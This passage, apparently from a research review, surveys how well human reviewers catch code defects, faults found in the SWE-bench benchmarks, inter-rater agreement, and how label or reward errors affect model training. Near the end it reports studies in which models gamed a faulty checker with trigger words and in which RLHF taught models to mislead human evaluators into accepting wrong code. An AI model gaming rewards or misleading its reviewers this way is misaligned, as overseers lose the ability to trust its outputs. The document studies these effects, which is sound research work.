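| Braz and colleagues (2021) | Ordinary bug | 146 | 52% |
| Tufano and colleagues | Mixed, mostly problems of maintainability | 24 | 50% (median) |
| Braz and colleagues (2021) | Unchecked number | 66 | 21% |
| Braz and colleagues (2022) | Outdated password protection | 33 | 21% |
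| Braz and colleagues (2022) | Sensitive data in an error log | 33 | 3% |

*Share of planted defects found by reviewers who had no AI help and no instruction to look for security flaws.*

These percentages depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose, so an average of them would not mean much. The participants in both Braz experiments were volunteers whose only reward was a $5 donation to charity, and some may have put in less effort than a paid contractor would. But they knew they were in an experiment and had only one short piece of code to review, so they may have been more attentive than a contractor who reviews code all week.

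### Why reviewers miss defects

Reviewers spend much of their effort on things other than bugs. Tufano and colleagues cite research by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which 77% of the problems reviewers identified concerned the code's maintainability, including its documentation and structure, and 23% concerned what the code did. Security comes up even less often. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source browser project, in which about 1% of review comments were about potential security flaws.

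Human reviewers also use comments to ask questions and share knowledge. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that over 95% of comments by AI agents were about improving the code or finding defects, while people's comments covered a broader range.

Reviewers may comment less on bugs than on clumsy code because most code contains fewer bugs, so counts of comments don't prove that they neglect bugs. A 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues provides better evidence because it changed what reviewers were looking for. The researchers randomly assigned 41 people to review the same code as the others, but with an instruction to look for security problems. Of these, 46% found the logging flaw, compared with 3% of those without the instruction, and 61% found the MD5 flaw, compared with 21%.

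Many of the reviewers who missed these flaws could therefore have found them. One participant who had received no instruction explained, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security." An AI developer can add such an instruction to its labelling guidelines at almost no cost, but reviewers who concentrate on security may pay less attention to everything else. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because the researchers had removed other problems from the code.

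Checklists added little to the instruction. One further group received a list of 22 security questions, and another received a list of seven that applied to this code. Both lists included questions that pointed to the two flaws. In each group, 46% found the logging flaw, the same as with the instruction alone. The MD5 flaw was found by 57% of the group with the long list and 68% of the group with the short one, but neither result differed significantly from that with the instruction alone.

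Even with an instruction, about half the reviewers missed the logging flaw and about four in ten missed the MD5 flaw. Lack of knowledge explains part of this. Most participants who noticed MD5 already knew it was unsafe, and many who missed it said they lacked the knowledge or experience. The one person who found the logging flaw without an instruction worked at a bank that sends staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. OpenAI's contractors had the same difficulty with libraries they didn't know.

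In the 2021 experiment, people who often reviewed code, or who usually thought about security when writing it, were more likely to find the flaw. Years of professional experience made no significant difference. When an AI developer hires reviewers, "five years of Python" may therefore matter less than whether they have seen the relevant type of bug before.

Time pressure and large changes are also popular explanations for missed defects. Programmers often trace the advice to review small changes slowly to a study at Cisco that finished in 2006. The study covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code by 50 developers over ten months, according to an article in CM Crossroads by the company whose review software Cisco used.

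The study is large, but it did not measure detection rates. Conley explains on his blog that the analysts took a random sample of 300 reviews, counted every change to the code that would not have happened without the review, and calculated the number of these "defects" per thousand lines. Nobody knew how many defects the reviewers had missed, so a low count for a large change could mean that they skimmed it or that there was less wrong with it. Conley also notes that reviewers sometimes spent very different amounts of time on the same code, and that the study found no clear explanation.

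In the 2022 security experiment, participants who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logging flaw, and those with longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither factor had a significant effect on finding the MD5 flaw. This may be because a reviewer who knows about MD5 can spot it in a single line, while finding the logging flaw requires following the user's data from one part of the function to another. The researchers did not assign people to work quickly or slowly, so diligence may explain both why some reviewers took longer and why they found the logging flaw.

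Reviewers would still miss some defects if they had more time. OpenAI's contractors spent fifty minutes on a few dozen lines, far longer than most programmers would spend on a change of that size, and missed many of the bugs.

### Reviewing code written by AI

The Braz experiments used code that researchers had written, and Tufano and colleagues mostly adapted existing programs. Labelling contractors review code written by models, which may be harder to judge because it tends to look tidy whether or not it works. In the shared-list bug described earlier, for example, the faulty line is shorter and neater than the correct loop. A 2024 study found that training a model with RLHF led time-limited evaluators to accept more wrong programs from it.

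Recent experiments have mostly tested whether reviewers behave differently when they believe AI wrote the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. The researchers labelled some passages as written by an AI tool, although people had written all of the code. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

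Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. On one complex function of 25 lines, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. Many said they had also read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements did not support this. In careful line-by-line reading, the eyes make shorter jumps between the points where they rest, and the length of participants' jumps hardly changed.

It is unclear whether the extra seconds helped, because the researchers planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found. The interviews suggest that a label could make reviewers better at noticing some faults and worse at noticing others. Participants who trusted AI expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor style, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic.

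A larger experiment at Microsoft found that a similar label did not change reviewers' ratings of the code or its author. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 of the company's engineers review the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said the author had used AI and whether it presented the author as a junior or a very senior engineer. Nearly all of the reviewers used AI to write code themselves, so reviewers elsewhere might react differently.

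Engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it. The difference was small, but it shows that information unrelated to the code can affect professional reviewers' judgements. An AI developer can guard against a similar bias by hiding which model wrote an answer, as OpenAI did when its contractors compared critiques.

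Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, and some engineers left no comments on them. This happened often enough that Butler and colleagues began requiring at least one comment partway through the experiment. They do not report how many of the bugs the engineers found.

Records from real projects give indirect evidence. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. The reviewers may have been more careful with AI-written code, or it may have had more problems to discuss.

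None of this shows whether a fluent style makes bugs harder to find. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how reviewers decide to trust AI-written changes, notes that evidence is limited even on how approval decisions differ between human and AI code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of fatigue and of reviewers' tendency to rely too much on automated output. A direct test would plant the same bug in model-written and human-written versions of a program, hide who wrote which, and count how many reviewers find it in each.

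## How far do experts agree, and how clean is a dataset after they have checked it?

Experienced programmers often disagree about whether code is good, and a dataset that several of them have checked can still contain many faults. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks for grading AI models. In 2024 three developers checked each task in a large sample, and OpenAI kept only tasks that all three had passed. When engineers looked again in 2026, they found faults in at least 16% of the tasks that OpenAI had kept.

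Each SWE-bench task consists of a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code from before the fix. A model has to write a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it, which come from the pull request that originally solved the problem.

The engineers judged the task descriptions and the tests, not code written by AI. The case is still informative because judging a test, like labelling, means reading unfamiliar code and working out what is wrong with it. Developers also train models on similar tasks, such as those in SWE-Gym, where unfair tests reject correct code. Judging tests is harder than ordinary labelling in one way, because the engineer has to imagine correct fixes that nobody has written yet.

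### The 2024 campaign

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers experienced in Python screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own engineers had labelled. Three developers then labelled each task separately. On a scale from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe), they rated how vague the description was and whether the task's own tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use.

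OpenAI used the worst of each task's three ratings, so one developer's objection was enough to remove a task. At least one developer objected to the description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI also removed tasks with other major problems, which brought the total removed to 68.3% of the sample. It chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, favouring those that would take a programmer more than an hour, and called the result SWE-bench Verified.

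This rule discards good tasks to keep out bad ones, and OpenAI calls it probably overzealous. Most of the objections were not unanimous. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which reuses OpenAI's published labels, reports that at least one developer objected to about 650 descriptions, but all three objected to only 61. For the tests, the figures are about 1,040 and 321.

### Faults that three reviewers missed

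OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on a second check of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. One task came from a report about a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The requested change was to show each value's type when the programmer had declared it. The original fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the name does not appear in the report. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails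 before the tests start.

In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for things the description had not asked for. One description reported that a mathematical function, `nthroot_mod`, failed to return zero when zero was a valid answer. The original pull request had fixed this and two other problems in the function, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the problem in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

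The engineers found 59.4% of the 138 tasks flawed, which is 82 tasks, so by their verdicts at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. The 59.4% rate does not apply to all 500 because OpenAI selected the 138 for inconsistent model performance, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes. Unfair tests make models fail, so tasks with such tests were bound to be over-represented.

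The other 362 tasks may also include flawed ones. A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorised the original fix from its training data, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI models judge all 500 tasks to estimate how many were unfair, meaning that their tests demanded unstated details. Both models flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On tasks that people had already assessed, the pair identified 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Those tasks were clear-cut, though, so the models were probably less accurate on the rest.

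Aggarwal and Hu also had an AI model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, and 61% of 2,186 previously failing fixes then passed. Some may have passed only because the new tests were weaker, since 29% of failing fixes also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Even so, the true rate is very likely above the earlier estimate of 5–10% on the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark on new models. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

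It is not very surprising that so many faults got past three reviewers. If each reviewer independently catches half of the faulty tasks, roughly the detection rate in many code review experiments, one faulty task in eight gets past all three. If 700 of the 1,699 tasks had been faulty, about 88 would have survived, or 16% of the roughly 540 left. The 700 is only a guess, but the example shows that careful reviewers could have missed this many. The reviewers also may not have known the projects beforehand, although OpenAI gave them time to study each one.

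The 2024 campaign also asked reviewers only one thing about the tests, which was whether they would reject valid solutions. It was not designed to find tests that were too weak, and reviewers could report such problems only in a free-text box. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed the old ones. The SWE-ABS researchers had first inspected the new tests and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests required details of the original fix. Making tests stricter can therefore cause them to reject valid solutions, which is the fault the 2024 reviewers were trying to remove.

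### A second benchmark, with machines choosing what people check

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of harder tasks from the data company Scale AI. In July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts to solve them, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways:

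- AI agents examined each task several times and could run its tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This process judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before seeing the automatic analysis. This process judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1%.

Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

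The engineers and the agents also differed about what was wrong. Where the agents had named a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The biggest difference was over tests that were too weak, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

The engineers did not check the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed. Reviewing only suspicious tasks may also have led them to expect faults. None of the 286 tasks had "not broken" as its most common verdict.

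Engineers in a later project were more willing to reject a machine's warning. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI repaired the benchmark. Their audits, which relied mainly on AI, flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers checked every flag and cited the line of code that supported their verdict. They left 45 tasks unchanged because the flags were wrong. More than half of those flags were for task descriptions that supposedly gave away the solution.

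A final pass over the whole benchmark then found many faults that the audits had missed. The team repaired or removed 141 tasks because the tests required something that the description didn't mention, and in 94 of these only the final pass found the problem. In total, the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. This 66% is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because in 223 of the 480 the only specific repair was to files such as the scripts that run the tests.

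### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two reviewers give the same label. This can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers judge the same 100 programs:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer accepts** | 82 | 8 |
| **First reviewer rejects** | 8 | 2 |

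They agree on 84 programs, which sounds good. But each of them accepts 90% of the programs, so even if they labelled at random at that rate, they would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, and agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers rejected ten programs each and had only two in common. If each had rejected half of the programs and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.68.

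Kappa can be low even when reviewers are not guessing. For *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two researchers marked the kinds of information in all 500 problem reports from SWE-bench Verified. They agreed 96.6% of the time on whether a report contained a summary, but kappa was close to zero. Nearly every report had a summary, so there were too few without one to test whether the researchers could tell the difference.

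Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of reviewers and to ratings on a scale. By convention, a value above 0.8 is acceptable and a value between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. Some researchers instead report correlation, which *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) describes as a weaker concept than agreement. If one reviewer scores every program exactly one point lower than another, their scores correlate perfectly, but the reviewers never agree.

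OpenAI's 2024 labels show why the correction matters. All three developers gave the same verdict on the description in 1,110 of the 1,699 tasks, and on the tests in 981. When the verdict was split, one of the three possible pairs of developers still agreed, so average agreement between two developers was 77% on the descriptions and 72% on the tests. After correction for chance, agreement was higher on the tests. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) gives an alpha of 0.24 for the descriptions (0.21 elsewhere) and 0.41 for the tests. The developers considered most descriptions clear, so they would often have agreed on them by chance.

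Both values are far below the conventional minimum. Oliva and colleagues then tried the same labelling themselves, with seven software engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional experience. They spent a week studying OpenAI's labels and settling unclear cases, and met at least weekly to discuss conflicts. Over the next seven weeks, two people labelled each of 840 tasks from SWE-Gym. Their weekly alpha never reached 0.67, and for the tests it once fell slightly below zero.

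Familiarity with the code seems to have helped the researchers agree. They agreed most about tests in the first week, when many of the tasks came from a project they had already discussed in depth. They agreed least in a week when they worked on a project whose subject they did not know well. They conclude that labelling such tasks on a large scale is impractical without people who work on each project.

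### Agreement about the code itself

Developers also disagree when they compare two programs. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 developers compare pairs of AI-written solutions and choose the one they would use. Three developers judged each of 309 pairs and could skip a pair if they saw no difference. Their preferences did not conflict on only 145 pairs, or 47%. If all three had flipped coins, they would have agreed on 25%.

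For larger sets of labels, the published agreement figures depend heavily on what the researchers removed. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.897 for their coding comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement and small differences are penalised less than large ones. They calculated it after keeping only the three closest labels for each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, reports that kappa for the helpfulness of general answers rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the same kind of selection and further quality checks.

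Agreement is lowest on style. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the ratings nine computer science students gave to 124 short pieces of Java code and found an alpha of 0.23 for readability. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), groups of four people graded the same student programs. Average alpha was below 0.1 for each of elegance, readability and documentation, and people with a year of grading experience were no more consistent than beginners. By contrast, *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.60 for developers judging automatic repairs to programs.

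| What people judged | Who judged it | Agreement, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which coding answer is better, after filtering (Wang and colleagues) | People with software engineering experience | 0.90 |
| Automatic repairs (*An LLM-as-Judge Metric*) | Developers | 0.60 |
| Whether tests are fair (Oliva and colleagues) | Professional developers | 0.41 |
| Whether a task description is clear (Oliva and colleagues) | Professional developers | 0.21 or 0.24 |
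| Readability of Java code (He and colleagues) | Students | 0.23 |
| Elegance, readability and documentation (*How Consistent Are Humans*) | Graders | Below 0.1 |

The studies used different measures and different kinds of reviewers, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, the pattern is plausible, because reviewers can often settle whether a repair works by running it, but they have no such check for elegance. Similarly, McAleese and colleagues found that OpenAI's contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

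A single agreement figure also doesn't show an AI developer whether reviewers disagreed slightly about every item or strongly about half of them. In a study by He and colleagues, six volunteers rated descriptions of code changes from 0 to 4. For nearly half of the descriptions, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

### Mistakes and differences of standard

Low agreement can mean that some reviewers made mistakes, or that the reviewers had different standards and no single label was right. The shared-list function from earlier is broken, so a reviewer who accepts it has made a mistake. But when two working programs differ only in how many comments they have, reviewers can prefer either one without being wrong.

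To measure mistakes separately, Liu and colleagues gave the developers other pairs in which one program was known to be more correct, faster or more secure, and took the majority verdict of three people. Depending on the property, the majority failed to identify the better program in 15.1% to 40.3% of pairs. None of the developers had reported low confidence in their labels, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the mistakes.

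In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, experts compared 2,944 pairs of programs in which both were meant to work. To take part, they first had to show that they could tell which program had more comments or was split into more functions. When comparing two programs that calculated Fibonacci numbers, one expert strongly preferred the version with more comments, and the other two preferred the version with fewer. All three could see the difference but valued it differently. Project maintainers also differ in their standards. When some of them reviewed human-written changes that had already been merged, they accepted only 68%.

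Reviewers' mistakes put false accepts and false rejects into the training data, and adding reviewers does not help if they all miss the same problem. In OpenAI's 2024 data, all three developers considered the tests adequate in 660 tasks. For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, two researchers rechecked these labels and removed 148, mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the task description did not give. By their reading of OpenAI's criteria, up to 22% of the unanimous approvals were wrong.

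When reviewers hold different standards, an AI developer that trains on the majority's preference teaches the model the taste of whoever was hired, as if it were a fact about good code. If the developer keeps all the labels, they partly cancel out and the model learns little from them. Hiring more reviewers gives a more accurate picture of how opinion is divided but does not produce a right answer. The formula that Wong and Tan used to combine marks would give less weight to a reviewer with unusual taste, as if that reviewer were unreliable. The simplest remedy is for the developer to choose a standard and write it into the guidelines, as Wang and colleagues did for comments.

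He and colleagues argue that subjective criteria may have no single true rating, and that researchers should not treat the median of several ratings as one. This is a good objection to many measures of code quality, but it does not justify disagreement about whether a program works.

The best way to combine labels therefore depends on why reviewers disagree. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs with large disagreements because the task might be too subjective or reviewers might have missed something important. Discarding a pair makes sense if the task is too subjective. But if reviewers missed something, the one with the unusual label may be the only one who found the bug, and keeping only the three closest labels could remove the most valuable one. OpenAI's 2024 rule, by contrast, was that a single objection decided the outcome, which protects against missed faults but also lets the strictest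 reviewer decide matters of taste.

Evidence can settle some disagreements without a vote. After the engineers on SWE-Bench Pro V2 had rewritten a description, Dan and colleagues gave it to another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution. They released the new description only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests. One success shows that a person can pass the tests using only the description, though it does not prove that the tests would accept every correct program.

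Cleaner tasks also seem to produce better models. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* trained an AI filter on labels that all the human reviewers had agreed on, then used it to remove doubtful tasks from a training set of 5,000. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on solutions to the remaining tasks solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified and outperformed one trained on the unfiltered set by 21.7%. The benchmark's faults make the exact scores uncertain, but the experiment suggests that expert labels can help with training even when experts agree on only part of the data.

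## How accurate must the labels be to improve training?

Labels can improve training even when reviewers miss half of the defects, as long as their mistakes are random. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn the pattern. So no single accuracy threshold works for every use. The effect on training is easiest to calculate when a developer discards the code that a reviewer rejects and trains on the rest.

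### What one review does to a batch of code

Three numbers determine the purity of the accepted code:

- *p*, the share of programs that are sound before review
- *s*, the share of sound programs that the reviewer accepts
- *f*, the share of defective programs that the reviewer accepts

Sound programs that the reviewer accepts make up *p*·*s* of the batch, and defective ones that get through make up (1 − *p*)·*f*. Therefore:

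purity = *p*·*s* / (*p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of sound programs and 50% of defective ones, which is similar to the miss rate in many of the experiments on planted bugs. If 80 programs in 100 are sound, the reviewer accepts 76 of them, along with 10 of the 20 defective ones. The share of sound programs rises from 80% before review to 76/86, or about 88%, among those accepted. If a better model writes the code and 95 programs in 100 are sound, the same reviewer raises the share only from 95% to about 97%.

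| | 80% sound before review | 95% sound before review |
|---|---|---|
| Purity after review | 88.4% | 97.3% |
| Reviews per defect removed | 10 | 40 |
| Sound programs discarded per defect removed | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The number of reviews per defect removed is 1 / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)), so it grows as defects become rarer. In the better batch, about two thirds of the programs the reviewer rejects are correct.

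Review therefore yields less as models improve, although it still removes nearly half of the contamination in both batches. The calculation assumes that the reviewer does equally well on both. That is probably too generous, since OpenAI expects the remaining mistakes to be subtler. If the reviewer catches only one in five defects in the better batch, it takes 100 reviews to remove one defect, and purity rises by less than a percentage point.

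Review multiplies the odds that a program is sound by *s*/*f*, which is 1.9 in this example. So a reviewer who rejects sound and defective programs at the same rate leaves purity unchanged, however many they reject.

### A second reviewer

A developer can require two reviewers to approve each program. If the reviewers miss bugs independently, they both accept only 5 of the 20 defective programs in the first batch. They also both accept about 72 of the 80 sound programs, so purity reaches 93.5%. The second reviewer reads only the 86 programs that the first accepted, or about 17 for each additional defective program removed.

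But a 50% miss rate can also mean that every reviewer finds the same half of the bugs. In that case, the second reviewer removes no further defects. Purity falls slightly, to 87.8%, if the second reviewer rejects a few more sound programs.

Real bugs are somewhere in between. Experiments by Braz and colleagues showed that some are much easier to find than others. Suppose that 10% of reviewers miss each easy bug, 90% miss each hard one, and the two kinds are equally common. Each reviewer still misses half of the bugs on average, but a pair misses 41% of them, not the 25% it would miss if all bugs were equally hard to find, and purity reaches only about 90%.

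AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, cites a study in which the votes of nine leading AI judges gave about as much information as two independent votes. A second reviewer should therefore help more if they know different libraries from the first or are told to look for different faults.

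### A second label or a new program?

The second reviewer could spend the same time labelling a program that nobody has looked at. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied this choice for machine learning in general in *Get Another Label?*, when online marketplaces had made inexpert labels cheap. The better choice depends largely on what an unlabelled item costs. They found that when items cost something to prepare, even labelling every item several times can be considerably better than labelling each one once.

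In a hypothetical example, a coding task costs $90 to prepare, a label costs $10, and each labeller is right 80% of the time. For $3,000, a developer can buy 30 tasks with one label each and can expect 24 correct labels and 6 wrong ones. The same money buys 25 tasks with three labels each. If the labellers' errors are independent, the majority will be right on about 22 tasks and wrong on fewer than 3. Buying three labels per task therefore loses the developer fewer than two correct labels and avoids more than three wrong ones.

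If the tasks were free, the developer would be choosing between 300 single labels and 100 majority verdicts. Choosing the majority verdicts would mean 150 fewer correct labels and 50 fewer wrong ones, which is usually worse for training.

A model can write another program very cheaply, so when experts accept or reject model output, labelling a new program will often be a better use of their time than checking an existing label. A bug-fixing task with a working codebase and hidden tests costs much more to build. The developer will also use the same tests to grade many attempts, repeating any error in them each time, so a second check of the tests is easier to justify.

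*Get Another Label?* found that choosing which items to relabel, based on how uncertain each label was, generally worked better than treating every item alike. However, rechecking only disputed labels will not catch bugs that every reviewer missed.

### Training on the code that survives

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied a model that learns from another model's answers after an imperfect checker has removed some of them. They proved that the new model becomes perfectly accurate if the share of wrong answers before filtering is below *s*/(*s* + *f*), and learns the exact opposite of the truth if the share is above that. The share is below this threshold exactly when purity is above 50%. For the reviewer in the example, the threshold is 65%.

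The proof covers simple classifiers that sort items into two classes, with unlimited training data and a checker that judges each item independently. With two classes, if one is wrong, the other must be right, but a program can be wrong in many ways, so 50% purity is not a sensible target for code.

The researchers also tested the idea on a harder task, calculating the eigenvalues of small matrices. Their first model solved about 20% of these to within 1%. They trained new models on up to 10 million of its answers. Without filtering, even 10 million answers produced a worse model than the original. They then tried filters that kept every correct answer and a random share of the wrong ones. With 10 million answers, the new model overtook the original once the filter removed about half of the wrong answers, and a perfect filter nearly doubled its accuracy.

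At that turning point, only about a third of the accepted answers would have been correct, well below the theorem's 50%. Some of the rest were presumably close to correct, since an answer off by 2% counted as wrong. This is encouraging if reviewers miss half of the defects, but a program with a serious bug may not be close to a working one.

In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues used models to select news summaries written by Llama-2. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on the summaries it selected worked only about as well as training on a random selection. Training on Llama-2's own selections worked better. Similarly, a good programmer isn't necessarily good at telling which of a model's programs are sound, so a developer should measure *s* and *f* on the code that reviewers will judge.

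### Labels as rewards

In reinforcement learning, the developer keeps the defective programs too, and the model learns from the contrast. If an accepted program earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, sound programs earn *s* on average and defective ones earn *f*. Random errors therefore shrink the gap between these averages from 1 to *s* − *f*. For the reviewer in the example, the gap is 0.45, so training still favours sound programs, but less strongly.

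Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how this affects a common training method called GRPO. The model attempts each problem several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the spread of rewards in the group, and makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. In their mathematical model, any positive gap leads to the same final accuracy as perfect rewards, though a gap of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. With no gap, the model learns nothing, and with a negative gap, wrong answers come to dominate.

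To test how accurate the labels must be, researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the test results. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| Gap (*s* − *f*) | Sound programs rejected | Defective programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
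| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the theory. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models with noisy rewards were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy rewards lead to the same final accuracy.

False accepts did more harm than false rejects at the same gap, but this may not hold for stronger models. When most attempts fail, a checker that never accepts defective code gives few rewards, so the rewards vary little and each one counts for more. This more than doubles the initial speed of learning here, according to Rad and colleagues' formula. Once more than half of the attempts are sound, the checker that never rejects sound code has the advantage.

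Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a larger, 8-billion-parameter model tolerated random errors well. They trained it on 374 exercises from MBPP and reversed the test results of every attempt at a random share of them. With up to 20% of the exercises reversed, the final score stayed within one point of the 89.0% it reached with correct rewards. At 30% it was two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. Because there were only 90 test exercises, the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

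The distribution of the errors mattered as well as their number. Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 86.4% when they reversed the results of 10% of individual attempts, and 89.1% when they reversed the results of 10% of whole exercises. Errors on individual attempts distort the comparison between good and bad programs in a group.

The errors also changed each time the model returned to an exercise, so a result that was wrong on one visit was usually correct on the next. An expert's mistaken label, however, stays in the dataset and gives the same wrong signal every time.

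### Errors that a model can learn

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of errors that follow a pattern by training two models to add and subtract decimals. A computer can check the answers exactly, so the researchers could build specific faults into the checker and track their effect.

In one test, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The models learned to start with that word but kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, and their progress stalled. In another, the word was "python". The models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and their accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that one model's final accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

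The outcome depended on how often the model already used the pattern and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Rare patterns that went with wrong answers disappeared. The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Models did worse when the checker accepted only answers that were slightly too high, or only those slightly too low, than when it accepted both, even though accepting both meant more errors at the start.

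False rejects were less harmful than false accepts. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step was mostly enough to get a stalled model improving again, but it had to be used on every second step to prevent a collapse.

Reviewers can have subtle biases that a reward model learns from their labels. For instance, the reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on coding labels favoured long and heavily formatted answers. If reviewers are more likely to miss a bug in a well-commented program, the code model can get a higher reward by adding comments than by fixing bugs. Random mistakes do less damage in RLHF because they have no consistent pattern for the reward model to learn, and they tend to average out with enough labels.

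RLHF can make human reviewers more likely to accept a model's wrong programs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people's false accepts rose much more after training on an imperfect reward than after training on true correctness, which for programs meant passing all the tests. So *f* can increase during training, and a detection rate measured beforehand will then be too high.

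Some persistent errors do not get worse in this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors already present in MBPP's unit tests. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that stricter tests rejected, and that about half of these false accepts proved to be wrong on inspection. The weak tests inflated the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on other exercises hardly changed, and the false accepts did not become more common over 800 steps.

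### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Unlike Plesner and colleagues, Zhu and Kang found no safe level of label error (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026). They were responding to earlier reports that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. They rechecked one set of supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16% were correct. After they removed these, a model trained entirely on wrong answers scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct answers.

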